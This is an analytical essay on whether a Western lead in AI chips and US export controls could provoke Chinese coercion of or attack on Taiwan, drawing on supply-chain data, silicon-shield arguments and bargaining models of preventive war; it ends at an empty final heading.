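# Would a Western lead in AI chips provoke Chinese military action against Taiwan or South Korea?

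## Chips, export controls and the forms military action could take

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips, and the United States and its partners control most of the world's supply. American companies design the leading chips, a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, South Korean companies supply most of the memory used with them, and Dutch, Japanese and American companies build the machines used to make them. Writers on the subject tend to call this group "the West", although it includes Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Since October 2022 the US government has used its position in the supply chain to limit what China can buy. China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force.

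Some analysts argue from these facts that if China's leaders came to believe they were losing the AI competition for good, they would have a reason to coerce, blockade or attack the places that make the chips. Others reply that Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan are political and much older than the AI boom, and that an attack would not close the gap. Much of the dispute is about "compute", the processing power available for training and running AI systems. A country with a compute advantage has more of it installed and is adding to it faster.

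### How an AI chip gets made

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, processors for the large parallel calculations that AI needs, are one example of how the supply chain works. Nvidia designs them in California but owns no chip factories, so it sends the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry (a company that makes chips other firms have designed). TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands knows how to build.

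That step produces the logic, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. The logic would sit idle most of the time without very fast memory next to it, so the accelerator also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory together on a shared base of fine wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The research group Epoch AI tracks these three inputs in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A shortage of any one of them holds up the finished product.

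TSMC's factory near Phoenix, Arizona, began making Blackwell wafers in October 2025. But Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay from early 2026, notes that Arizona makes only a portion of the chips and that they have to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so Epoch AI can estimate where the world's AI compute ends up largely from customs records, as 何 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news service in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

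Moving the chip supply chain out of Taiwan is slow. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the $52 to $56 billion the company planned to invest that year would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term in 2029. Sherry Hsiao, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026), doubts that the Arizona plants can make a meaningful difference in time, because labour and water are scarce there. Hsiao also notes that Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. Most of those suppliers would still be in Taiwan even if the Arizona plants were fully working.

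### What the US controls cover

Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, supports the controls of October 2022. In *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* (2023), he argues that China had a two-part plan: buy American AI chips for now, and develop Chinese replacements as soon as possible. The controls aimed to defeat both parts. Allen says they apply to the whole country because resellers had easily evaded an earlier ban on sales to the military. Georgetown University researchers reviewed 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product.

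The controls now reach four kinds of goods:

- AI chips above set performance thresholds.
- High-bandwidth memory, which the US government added in December 2024.
- Advanced chipmaking equipment. Japan and the Netherlands have adopted controls of their own here, and Allen put the three countries' combined share of global sales at nearly 90 percent.
- Certain foreign-made goods. Washington claims authority over some products that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software, which is how it can stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company, from making advanced chips for Huawei, China's main designer of AI processors.

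The main exception is Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation older than Blackwell. In late 2025 and early 2026 the Trump administration began to license its sale to China, with caps on volume, testing inside the United States and a 25 percent tariff, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Exporters must also show that the sales will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

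The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, and they also needed import licences, which Beijing grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. More recently, Kessler has pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. At least some of China's present shortfall therefore results from Beijing's own choices, not only from US controls.

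Washington has also bargained with the "affiliates rule", which extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that are at least half owned by those companies. According to the law firm Skadden's note *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), Washington suspended the rule in November 2025 while China suspended its expansive new controls on rare earths. The suspension ran through 9 November 2026, after which the rule was to return unless the Commerce Department extended the suspension.

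The export controls also have large gaps. Chinese companies may generally rent computing power in foreign data centres, subject to restrictions on end use and to sanctions lists. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party complains of this, and adds that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced bills to close such loopholes, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) expected objections from the White House and from industry. Predictions of how Beijing will react to US policy have to allow for this disagreement in Washington over the controls.

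### The gap in compute and the gap in models

China is far behind the United States in AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78 percent, according to figures 何 reports. China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18 percent, but many of those are weaker models.

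Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about 25 percent, equivalent to some five million Nvidia H100s, the 2022 chip usually used as a yardstick. The estimate for China excludes rented foreign compute and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google's figures imply a world total of about 20 million, so including the median would raise China's share to roughly 8 or 9 percent, which would still leave it far behind. If ByteDance and Tencent used their two H200 allowances in full, they would add compute equal to about 4 percent of what Google already had.

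Domestic production is unlikely to bring China quick relief either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

The gap in model quality looks quite different. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model first matched the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

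Three months may somewhat understate China's lag because, as Raschka says, American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag also depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds one about twice as long in cybersecurity. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, puts the American lead at six to nine months, which is still less than a year.

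The compute gap can also be expressed in time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. The United States has received roughly seven times as much compute as China, which is 2.8 doublings, or about 25 months at that pace. This rough estimate, which assumes steady growth on both sides and treats all compute as equally useful, suggests that China is about two years behind in hardware, compared with perhaps three to nine months in what its models can do. Methods spread between companies, and Chinese developers rent and smuggle chips, which would help China do more with less hardware. Training on the outputs of American models, which American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing, would also help.

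America's share of new compute has been rising, but the lag in Chinese models has not obviously grown. By Raschka's method, DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled markets in early 2025, was 130 days behind at release, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The trend in models would give a Chinese leader little cause for despair, though the trend in chips might give more.

### Taiwan's disputed status

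The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan. The losing side in the Chinese civil war moved its government there in 1949, and the island has since become a democracy of about 23 million people. The United States switched its recognition to Beijing in 1979, and it "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of the same year, the United States provides Taiwan with defensive arms and maintains its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island, but the Act does not commit it to fight. American presidents have mostly chosen to leave open whether they would defend Taiwan, a policy called strategic ambiguity. South Korea's position is much firmer because it has a mutual defence treaty with the United States and American troops on its soil, and China does not claim to rule it.

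### The ladder of military action

"Attack" is too broad a term to be useful because it covers both a coast guard inspection and an amphibious landing. It is better to distinguish five levels of escalation.

| Rung | What China would do | Likely effect on chip supply |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-zone pressure | Fly and sail military patrols nearby, hack networks, cut undersea cables, all short of open war | Small: nervous investors, dearer insurance |
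| Quarantine | Use coast guard and customs vessels to inspect shipping, and call it law enforcement | Delays, with Beijing choosing which cargoes pass |
| Blockade | Use armed force to stop ships and aircraft from reaching the island | Factories run short of imported fuel, chemicals and parts |
| Strikes on selected sites | Disable particular factories, power stations or ports with missiles or sabotage | Sudden and possibly lasting for years |
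| Invasion | Land troops and try to take control | Production stops, and the factories may not survive |

Grey-zone pressure on Taiwan is already routine, so more of it would be weak evidence of anything new. The difference between a quarantine and a blockade is partly legal. A blockade is an act of war, and a country can use a quarantine to try to get some of the same effect without that label.

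These options are ordered by how much force they involve, but more force does not always mean more damage to chip supply. Stratechery observes that China could destroy TSMC's factories with missiles without landing a soldier, and that might deprive the United States of more compute than months of quarantine would. China's choice of action would therefore be a clue to its motive. Strikes on a few buildings would be the direct way to take away a Western lead in AI, but they would be an odd first step if China wanted to rule Taiwan, because they would wreck the island's most valuable industry.

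### Preventive war, and what "provoke" means

A state begins a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive war because it expects an imminent attack. Both involve fear, but a state can begin an opportunistic war without it, when it sees a good chance to take something it already wants, perhaps because its opponent's forces are busy elsewhere.

The worry about chips is mainly that a Western lead would provoke a preventive war. In this scenario, China's leaders would expect the United States to gain overwhelming AI, conclude that their own position would never again be as good as it is now, and use force. They could also use force because they had wanted Taiwan all along and judged that the time was right, and for the first few weeks outside observers might not be able to tell which motive was behind it.

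The word "provoke" is similarly ambiguous. In the strong sense, a lead in chips provokes an attack that would not otherwise have happened. In a weaker sense, it only changes the date. Suppose that China would have attacked Taiwan in 2033 regardless, and that alarm about AI brings the attack forward to 2029. The lead then determines whether there is a war by 2030, but not whether there is one by 2035. The distinction matters here because, as Hsiao stresses in the Council on Foreign Relations article, Beijing's interest in Taiwan long predates large language models and does not depend on what the island's factories are worth.

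The United States would probably have more compute than China even without export controls, because its companies spend much more. If Beijing resents the controls, lifting them might reduce the risk of military action, even with most of the American lead in compute intact. But selling China some H200 chips will not help much if Beijing fears the lead itself.

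## The argument that a Western chip lead invites attack

The argument that chips could bring war to Taiwan reverses an older idea that they protect it. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) traces the term "silicon shield" to a 2000 newspaper article by Craig Addison. The idea was that Taiwan's semiconductors, like Kuwait's oil, were so valuable that the United States would step in to protect them. China later came to need the chips too, and the theory expanded to include its dependence. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours fewer military commitments abroad, describes the theory as holding that dependence on Taiwan's chips both deters China from invading and assures the island of American help.

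There are now four arguments that the chip factories ("fabs") no longer deter China from attacking, or even that they give it a reason to attack. China might attack because it would no longer lose much if the fabs were destroyed (lost restraint), because the United States would lose more (denial), because it wants the fabs for itself (seizure), or because the chance to hurt American AI will not last (the closing window). Writers often treat these arguments as one, but they rest on different premises and some conflict.

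### Lost restraint

In 2020, when Washington barred Huawei from using TSMC, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, warned that cutting China off would make TSMC less of a deterrent. He repeated the point in *Chips and China*, published three weeks after the controls of October 2022. China had good reason to leave TSMC alone, he argued, while TSMC made the advanced chips it needed. Once those chips stopped coming, he asked, "what use is TSMC to China?"

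The argument assumes that fear of losing the chips held Beijing back from attacking, that an attack would have ended the supply, and that export controls have already ended most of it. McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, argues that the more controls Washington imposes in peacetime, the smaller the shock to China when a war cuts off everything. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, add that the controls force China to pay for substitutes even without a war, and that a war would harm it less once it has paid for them.

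China seems to be adjusting in this way. Hsiao reports for the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese regulators are considering a rule to stop Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and others from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. Beijing also told China's big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* took as a sign of confidence in Chinese hardware. Beijing has since begun to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 case by case.

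So the direction of the effect is plausible, but the effect may be small. The controls cover only some of what TSMC makes, and the Taipei Times (2022) put China's share of the company's revenue at 10 to 12 percent. Losing access to chips is also only part of what a war would cost. Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable, AI can make it unstoppable* cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate of $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output, and China would bear much of that whether or not it bought from TSMC. Thompson himself still doubted in 2022 that there would be a war, because the American and Chinese economies were so entangled.

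If Taiwan's chip factories stopped being useful to China, China would have one less reason to hold back from attacking, but it would attack only if it had some other interest in the island.

### Denial

The prospect of denying America chips does give China a motive to attack Taiwan. If nearly all of America's AI chips come from there, wrecking the factories would slow American AI, and would slow Chinese AI less if China makes more of its own chips.

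A well-known version of the premise comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They note that China spends about as much on its chip industry each year as the United States committed in the entire CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American fabs. They conclude that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, and could turn a decisive Western advantage into a decisive Chinese one.

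That passage treats invasion as a danger whether or not the West leads in chips, noting that many analysts put the chance within a decade in double digits, and it recommends building fabs at home. Elsewhere, the paper warns that one state's pursuit of an AI "strategic monopoly" might tempt rivals into preventive action. It recalls that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the actions it envisages for AI are sabotage and attacks on data centres. The argument that a chip lead would provoke missile strikes on Taiwan therefore requires a further assumption, that fabs would make a better target.

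In his January 2026 Stratechery essay, Thompson argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would change to taking TSMC "off of the board".

Besides American dependence on Taiwan, the argument requires that the United States lose so much more than China that the gap between them narrows, and that Beijing value this enough to accept a probable war with a nuclear power. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* casts doubt on the first condition, since China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan and the United States might keep a good portion of its advantage. Destroying a fab would also leave chips already running in American data centres unaffected. War games and models of the chip supply are evidence about the size of the relative loss.

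China could also have a motive for denial that has little to do with AI. In 2022 Thompson thought Intel was only three to five years behind TSMC in advanced chips, so America could eventually recover from losing Taiwan's. He worried more about the older, cheaper chips in cars and appliances, which American companies had largely stopped making. In 2019 the United States had 9 percent of the market for the oldest category and 6 percent of the next, while China had 23 and 19 percent. Thompson guessed that China's shares had since risen to over 35 and nearly 30 percent. The more of these chips China makes, the more the loss of Taiwan would hurt America relative to China. Selling China every AI chip it wanted would not remove that motive.

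### Seizure

McKinney's second warning is that if China's efforts to replace foreign chips fail, taking Taiwan's chip industry by force might look like the only way to get ahead in computing. As evidence that people in China think this way, he cites Chen Wenling, a prominent economist who called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC.

McKinney's two warnings depend on opposite outcomes. China loses less when TSMC is gone if Huawei and its suppliers succeed, and gains more by capturing it if they fail. He concludes that controls raise the danger either way. That may be true, but the two dangers cannot both be large at once, and evidence for one tends to count against the other. For example, Hsiao argues that the proposed rule against using foreign foundries would make little sense for a government whose real aim was to seize TSMC's production. The rule does make sense for a government preparing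 to live without TSMC, so it supports the first warning and counts against the second.

For China to gain from seizing Taiwan's fabs, they must also still work after an invasion. Pham and Scholten think TSMC would invite an invasion if it could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone. But it needs Dutch lithography machines, German optics and lasers, American design software and Japanese chemicals. They call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of interlocked shields, and expect a conqueror to end up with factories that produce nothing. McKinney is less sure, because Chinese engineers have done surprisingly well with an older generation of lithography machines. In 2021 he and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded. ASML has since reportedly gained the ability to disable its lithography machines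 remotely.

The trouble with that remedy is that denial and seizure require opposite fates for the fabs. A China that wanted to deprive the United States of chips would be glad to see Taiwan wreck them. Suppose that *D* is what China gains if America loses the fabs, *S* is what it gains if America loses them and China gets them in working order, and *p* is the chance of capturing them intact. The chip-related gain from an invasion is then

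*pS* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

A reliable kill switch reduces *p* to zero but still leaves China a gain of *D*. It would therefore deter an attack meant to seize the fabs, but not one meant to cut off America's supply. The formula also shows how the two motives could combine, with China hoping to capture the fabs but expecting to benefit even if they were destroyed. The danger from that combination depends on Beijing's estimate of *D*, and *D* could be negative if losing Taiwan's chips hurt China more than the United States.

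### The closing window

If denying the United States Taiwan's chips works at all, it works best while the United States has no other source. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that cutting off Taiwan does less harm to American AI as TSMC's American plants take over more of the work. They think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. If China wanted to slow American AI, it would therefore do better to act before then, in what they call a "shrinking window of opportunity".

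They also point to several dates inside the window. Xi Jinping has told the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, a party congress that may be Xi's last as leader comes late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. Some American AI executives also expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of mental tasks, within a few years. Defense One (2025) similarly argues that Beijing's growing harassment of Taiwan looks more menacing if Beijing expects AGI within four years.

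Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that if Chinese leaders came to believe that they were falling irrevocably behind in AI, the pressure to disrupt America's progress would grow. But they also say that political considerations will "undoubtedly" matter most to Beijing, and that it is debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is close at all. China's leaders may be betting that Americans have overhyped it. China also has a weak economy and an army troubled by corruption scandals. The argument is mostly about the timing of an attack that Beijing might want for other reasons. With Chinese models only months behind American ones, China's leaders also seem some way from believing that they are irrevocably behind.

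It is also disputed how fast the window is closing. In *嫌台湾太远，美军方砸钱推芯片回流*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports that Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October 2026 that he did not know how Trump had worked out his forecast of a half share for the United States. Kung expected Taiwan still to make 70 to 80 percent of the world's chips in 2035 (Cheng, 2026). On Trump's figures, a Chinese planner has perhaps three years before the window closes. If Kung is right, China has no need to hurry, and the closing-window argument loses most of its force.

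Thompson's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (Stratechery, February 2025) argues that China has held off partly because its military and industrial position improved each year relative to America's. The prospect that the United States will develop militarily important AI while China is cut off makes waiting a disadvantage. Thompson thinks the prudent course then becomes "to move sooner rather than later". His deadline is the arrival of that AI, whereas Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's is the completion of the fabs. Finishing the Arizona plants early would close the window they describe but would not relieve China's fear of what American AI might become.

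In 2022 Thompson worried mainly that China had less reason to leave TSMC alone. By 2025 he thought China might have a reason to hurry, and by 2026 he had described the conditions under which attacking TSMC would be China's best move.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

In the February 2025 essay, Thompson proposes making China need Taiwan again. He would let Chinese companies, even Huawei, have their chips made at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best products. He would also close the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking equipment, so that Chinese foundries fell further behind and Chinese customers went back to TSMC. The United States would subsidise factories for older chips and help Intel become a real alternative for advanced ones. Thompson calls parts of this "downright dangerous" and accepts that it would unleash Chinese AI. He approved when the Trump administration moved to allow H200 sales,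 and he repeated the rest of the proposal in January 2026.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, takes nearly the opposite position on chip sales. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) assumes that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will require millions of chips and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expects American companies to have those chips. If China gets them too, he argues, there will be two AI powers, and China could take a commanding lead by devoting more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China does not get them, the United States and its allies will be ahead at least temporarily, and might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI. He concludes that well-enforced export controls are the most important factor in deciding which happens. A year later,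 he compared selling H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

The essay does not mention Taiwan. This is a serious omission, because Thompson expects China to attack TSMC if the United States gains the lasting lead that Amodei hopes for. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes the dispute between the two as chiefly about timing. If transformative AI is two or three years away, the controls can keep China from using it at scale, but if it is a decade or more away, China will have built its own chip industry by then. Timing helps determine whether the controls would work, but on Thompson's account, earlier success would also bring the danger of an attack earlier.

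Amodei has a possible answer. He told ChinaTalk that an evenly matched race between the United States and China worries him. A China with equal AI and a larger industrial base could presumably take Taiwan at less risk than it can today, so a policy that reduces China's motive to attack might also improve its chances of winning.

Selling China chips to keep it dependent could also strengthen its AI developers and its military. A report described in *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that China could buy twice as much AI computing power as it can make if H200 sales were allowed. In the same item, Janet Egan of CNAS calls it "virtually impossible" to keep such chips from military users. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* cites estimates that China's leading foundry pays 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC to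 make comparable advanced chips, and that the share of its chips that are usable is about a third of TSMC's. Buying H200s would let Chinese developers avoid these manufacturing disadvantages.

I would expect a bigger problem on the Chinese side.

A policy of keeping China dependent works only if Beijing accepts dependence, and Beijing has rationed H200 imports and is considering keeping its companies away from foreign foundries. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who holds that trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. After several rounds of American controls, Chinese leaders have little reason to expect that. Thompson's tighter equipment ban would give them even less reason, since its purpose would be to leave China without an alternative.

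### Why the remedies conflict

Each of the four mechanisms calls for a different chip policy, and most of these policies make another mechanism worse.

| Mechanism | What China wants for the fabs | Policy that would reduce the risk | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost restraint | Nothing in particular: it can bear their loss | Sell China chips and access to TSMC | Strengthens Chinese AI |
| Denial | Destruction | Build fabs outside Taiwan | Creates a deadline while they are under construction |
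| Seizure | Capture in working order | Make the fabs useless to an occupier, and let China buy equipment to make its own chips | Lets China do without TSMC, which weakens restraint |
| Closing window | Destruction, soon | Finish the overseas fabs quickly, or move production so gradually that no deadline appears | The slow version leaves America exposed for longer |

The conflict over equipment is a particular problem for Thompson. Denying Chinese foundries equipment would make China value a working TSMC more, which would restore restraint if Beijing can buy from TSMC but strengthen the case for seizure if it cannot. His proposal therefore requires both tighter equipment controls and renewed access to TSMC, and by his own reasoning the controls without the access would be the worst combination.

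Pham and Scholten would instead limit the controls to technologies with direct military uses and set expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They concede that this assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who thought the danger was concentrated in the next few years would have more reason to prefer the technological edge.

### If the United States stops needing Taiwan

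Moving fabs to America also affects the half of the silicon shield that is meant to bring American help. The Taipei Times warned in 2022 that TSMC could diversify only so far before Taiwan lost the shield's protection. Pham and Scholten also argue that if the United States can make enough chips at home to get through a war over Taiwan, it will be less willing to defend the island. American officials have given Taiwan some reason for concern. Power Systems Design's *Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?* discusses a September 2025 interview in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked chip production to American military protection.

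For now the AI boom is probably giving the United States more reason to defend Taiwan. Benard and Feith (2026), in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, argue that a country determined to win the AI race cannot let its main rival control the industrial base it depends on. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that even TSMC's American plants strengthen the tie between the two economies, because they make Taiwanese production part of the American economy and give Washington more reason to avoid a disruption. Goldstein (2026), in *Don’t let Taiwan’s silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, expects much the same effect but objects to it. He argues that TSMC's investment may come to look like a large bribe, and that protecting its factories in Taiwan is no reason to fight a nuclear-armed China.

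These views conflict less than they appear to. A few plants in Arizona that still rely on Taiwan for packaging and research tie the two economies together, whereas a complete supply chain on American soil would separate them. Pham and Scholten make this distinction, approving of the Arizona plants but not of trying to copy the whole chain. Kung's forecast for 2035 implies that such a separation is a long way off.

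The prospect of chipmaking moving to the United States still matters for the closing-window argument, because it gives Beijing a reason to wait. Each new fab in Arizona makes an attack on Taiwan less useful if China mainly wants to stop American AI. Waiting also helps if China mainly wants to rule Taiwan, because each new fab makes the United States a little less likely to fight for the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that politics comes first for Beijing. If they are right, the move should tend to delay an attack, unless Chinese leaders also expect American AI to make Taiwan much harder to take later.

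## Bargaining theory: when expected decline leads to war

The closing-window argument assumes that a government expecting to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. Political scientists who model war as bargaining think this needs more explanation, because both sides could usually do better by making a deal. Their models help show how large, fast and lasting a Western lead in AI would have to look before it gave China a reason for war.

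### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides value. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments that know this do not settle beforehand. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range. The range still exists when the odds are uneven, but it shifts in favor of the stronger side. If one side would win 80 percent of the time, war is worth $60 to it and nothing to the other, so both gain from any deal that gives the stronger side between $60 and $100.

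For the same reason, Fearon argues that an expected shift in power is not enough to make war rational. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it should be willing to offer concessions that make peace the better choice for its rival. In the chip case, the United States would be the rising state and China the declining one, even though China has been gaining on America by most other measures for decades. Washington could in principle offer chips, a share of the benefits of AI, or concessions over Taiwan.

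Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. The first is that they have secrets about their own strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff. AI adds to these secrets: Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can help to estimate a data centre's capacity but cannot show what algorithms it is running. The second is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later.

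Some prizes may also be impossible to divide, although Fearon finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal. The United States, for example, bought Alaska from Russia and considered buying Cuba from Spain. Fearon concedes that nationalism has made territory much harder to trade. This applies to Taiwan, because Beijing wants sovereignty over the island and could hardly accept only part of it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that even when a prize can't be divided, both sides would prefer some agreements to war, such as a lottery with the same odds as the war. But the loser would have no reason to honour the result, which is again a commitment problem.

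### A worked example

In Powell's explanation of preventive war, a state that is weak now but expects to be strong later has to make concessions to its stronger rival to avoid an attack. It can make some of them today, but it has to promise the rest for later years, when it will be strong enough to break that promise. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

A simplified version with numbers shows when this happens. Let everything in dispute be worth 1. The declining state's expected winnings from a war are *p1* now and *p2* later, and a war costs it *c*. It gives the future a weight of *d* and the present a weight of 1 − *d*. If it fights now, it gets *p1* − *c*. If it waits, the best it can hope for in the present is that the rising state hands over everything, which is worth 1 − *d*. After that, the rising state will offer only as much as its rival could get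 by fighting late, which is *p2* − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. So the declining state fights now if

*p1* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(*p2* − *c*, 0).

With *d* = 0.9 and *p1* = 0.5, the result depends on how far the state expects to fall and on what the war would cost:

| Later war value (*p2*) | War cost (*c*) | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
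| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.19 | War |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |

In the first case, the rising state gives up everything it currently has, and that is still not enough to prevent war. A smaller decline or a more damaging war would keep the peace. If the same decline were spread over many years, the rising state could compensate its rival gradually, and no single year's loss would be worth a war.

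The example assumes that the rising state will later drive the hardest bargain it can. With *c* at 0.1, the declining state then fights if it expects *p2* to fall below about 0.43. If war would also cost the rising state 0.1, and it could be trusted to leave its rival everything both states save by not fighting, the declining state would fight only if it expected *p2* to fall below about 0.23. A drastic expected decline leads to war in both cases, but if the decline is moderate, China's decision depends heavily on how it expects a stronger America to behave.

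When both states care a great deal about the future, Powell's condition is that war follows if the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that would survive a war, exceeds the fraction the war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the chance of winning has to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, no fall is large enough, because it would have to exceed 100 points. A nuclear war between the United States and China could easily destroy more than half of the prize, so a Chinese leader would need to be fairly confident of keeping the war limited.

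Bargaining theory does not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### If the attack might not work

The worked example also assumes that a war settles the matter for good, and an attack on chip factories might not. Let *s* be the chance that the attack stops the shift in power. If it fails, the attacker has paid the cost of war and later has to bargain from its weaker position anyway. The value of attacking is then

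(1 − *d*)*p1* + *d*[*s* × *p1* + (1 − *s*) × max(*p2* − *c*, 0)] − *c*.

With the numbers from the first row of the table, attacking is worth 0.04 + 0.36*s*, where *s* is the chance of success, and waiting is worth 0.19. Attacking is therefore better only if the chance of success is above about 42 percent. If the cost of war were twice as high, the threshold would be about 56 percent.

Success here means keeping the United States from gaining AI that changes the balance of power. That is much harder than destroying a factory, because the United States would still have its existing chips and would start to rebuild production elsewhere. A delay of a few years would help China only if it used the time to catch up, and it would have to do so without Taiwanese chips. So *s* could be quite low even if Chinese missiles hit every target. A quarantine would do China less harm than launching strikes,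 but it would also be less likely to stop American AI for good.

### Chips as a concession

In Powell's model, a rising state cannot be trusted to keep a promise such as sharing the benefits of AI later. Chips are a more reliable concession because the United States cannot easily take them back once they are in a Chinese data centre. They also shrink the shift in power that China is worried about. The H200 allowances for ByteDance and Tencent are less effective than they could be, because most of those chips have to stay outside the mainland, where the United States could more easily cut off access.

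One worry is that having more chips would put China in a better position to demand still more. Powell discusses a 1996 model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is a source of power. They never fight as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, because one side keeps demanding exactly as much as the other will accept without a war. Bargaining can break down if a single concession causes a sudden jump in power, and Powell shows that when war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, the jump has to be fairly large for this to happen. Capped sales of an older chip look like a gradual concession, while giving Huawei full access to TSMC might cause a sudden jump.

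### Trade that leaders expect to lose

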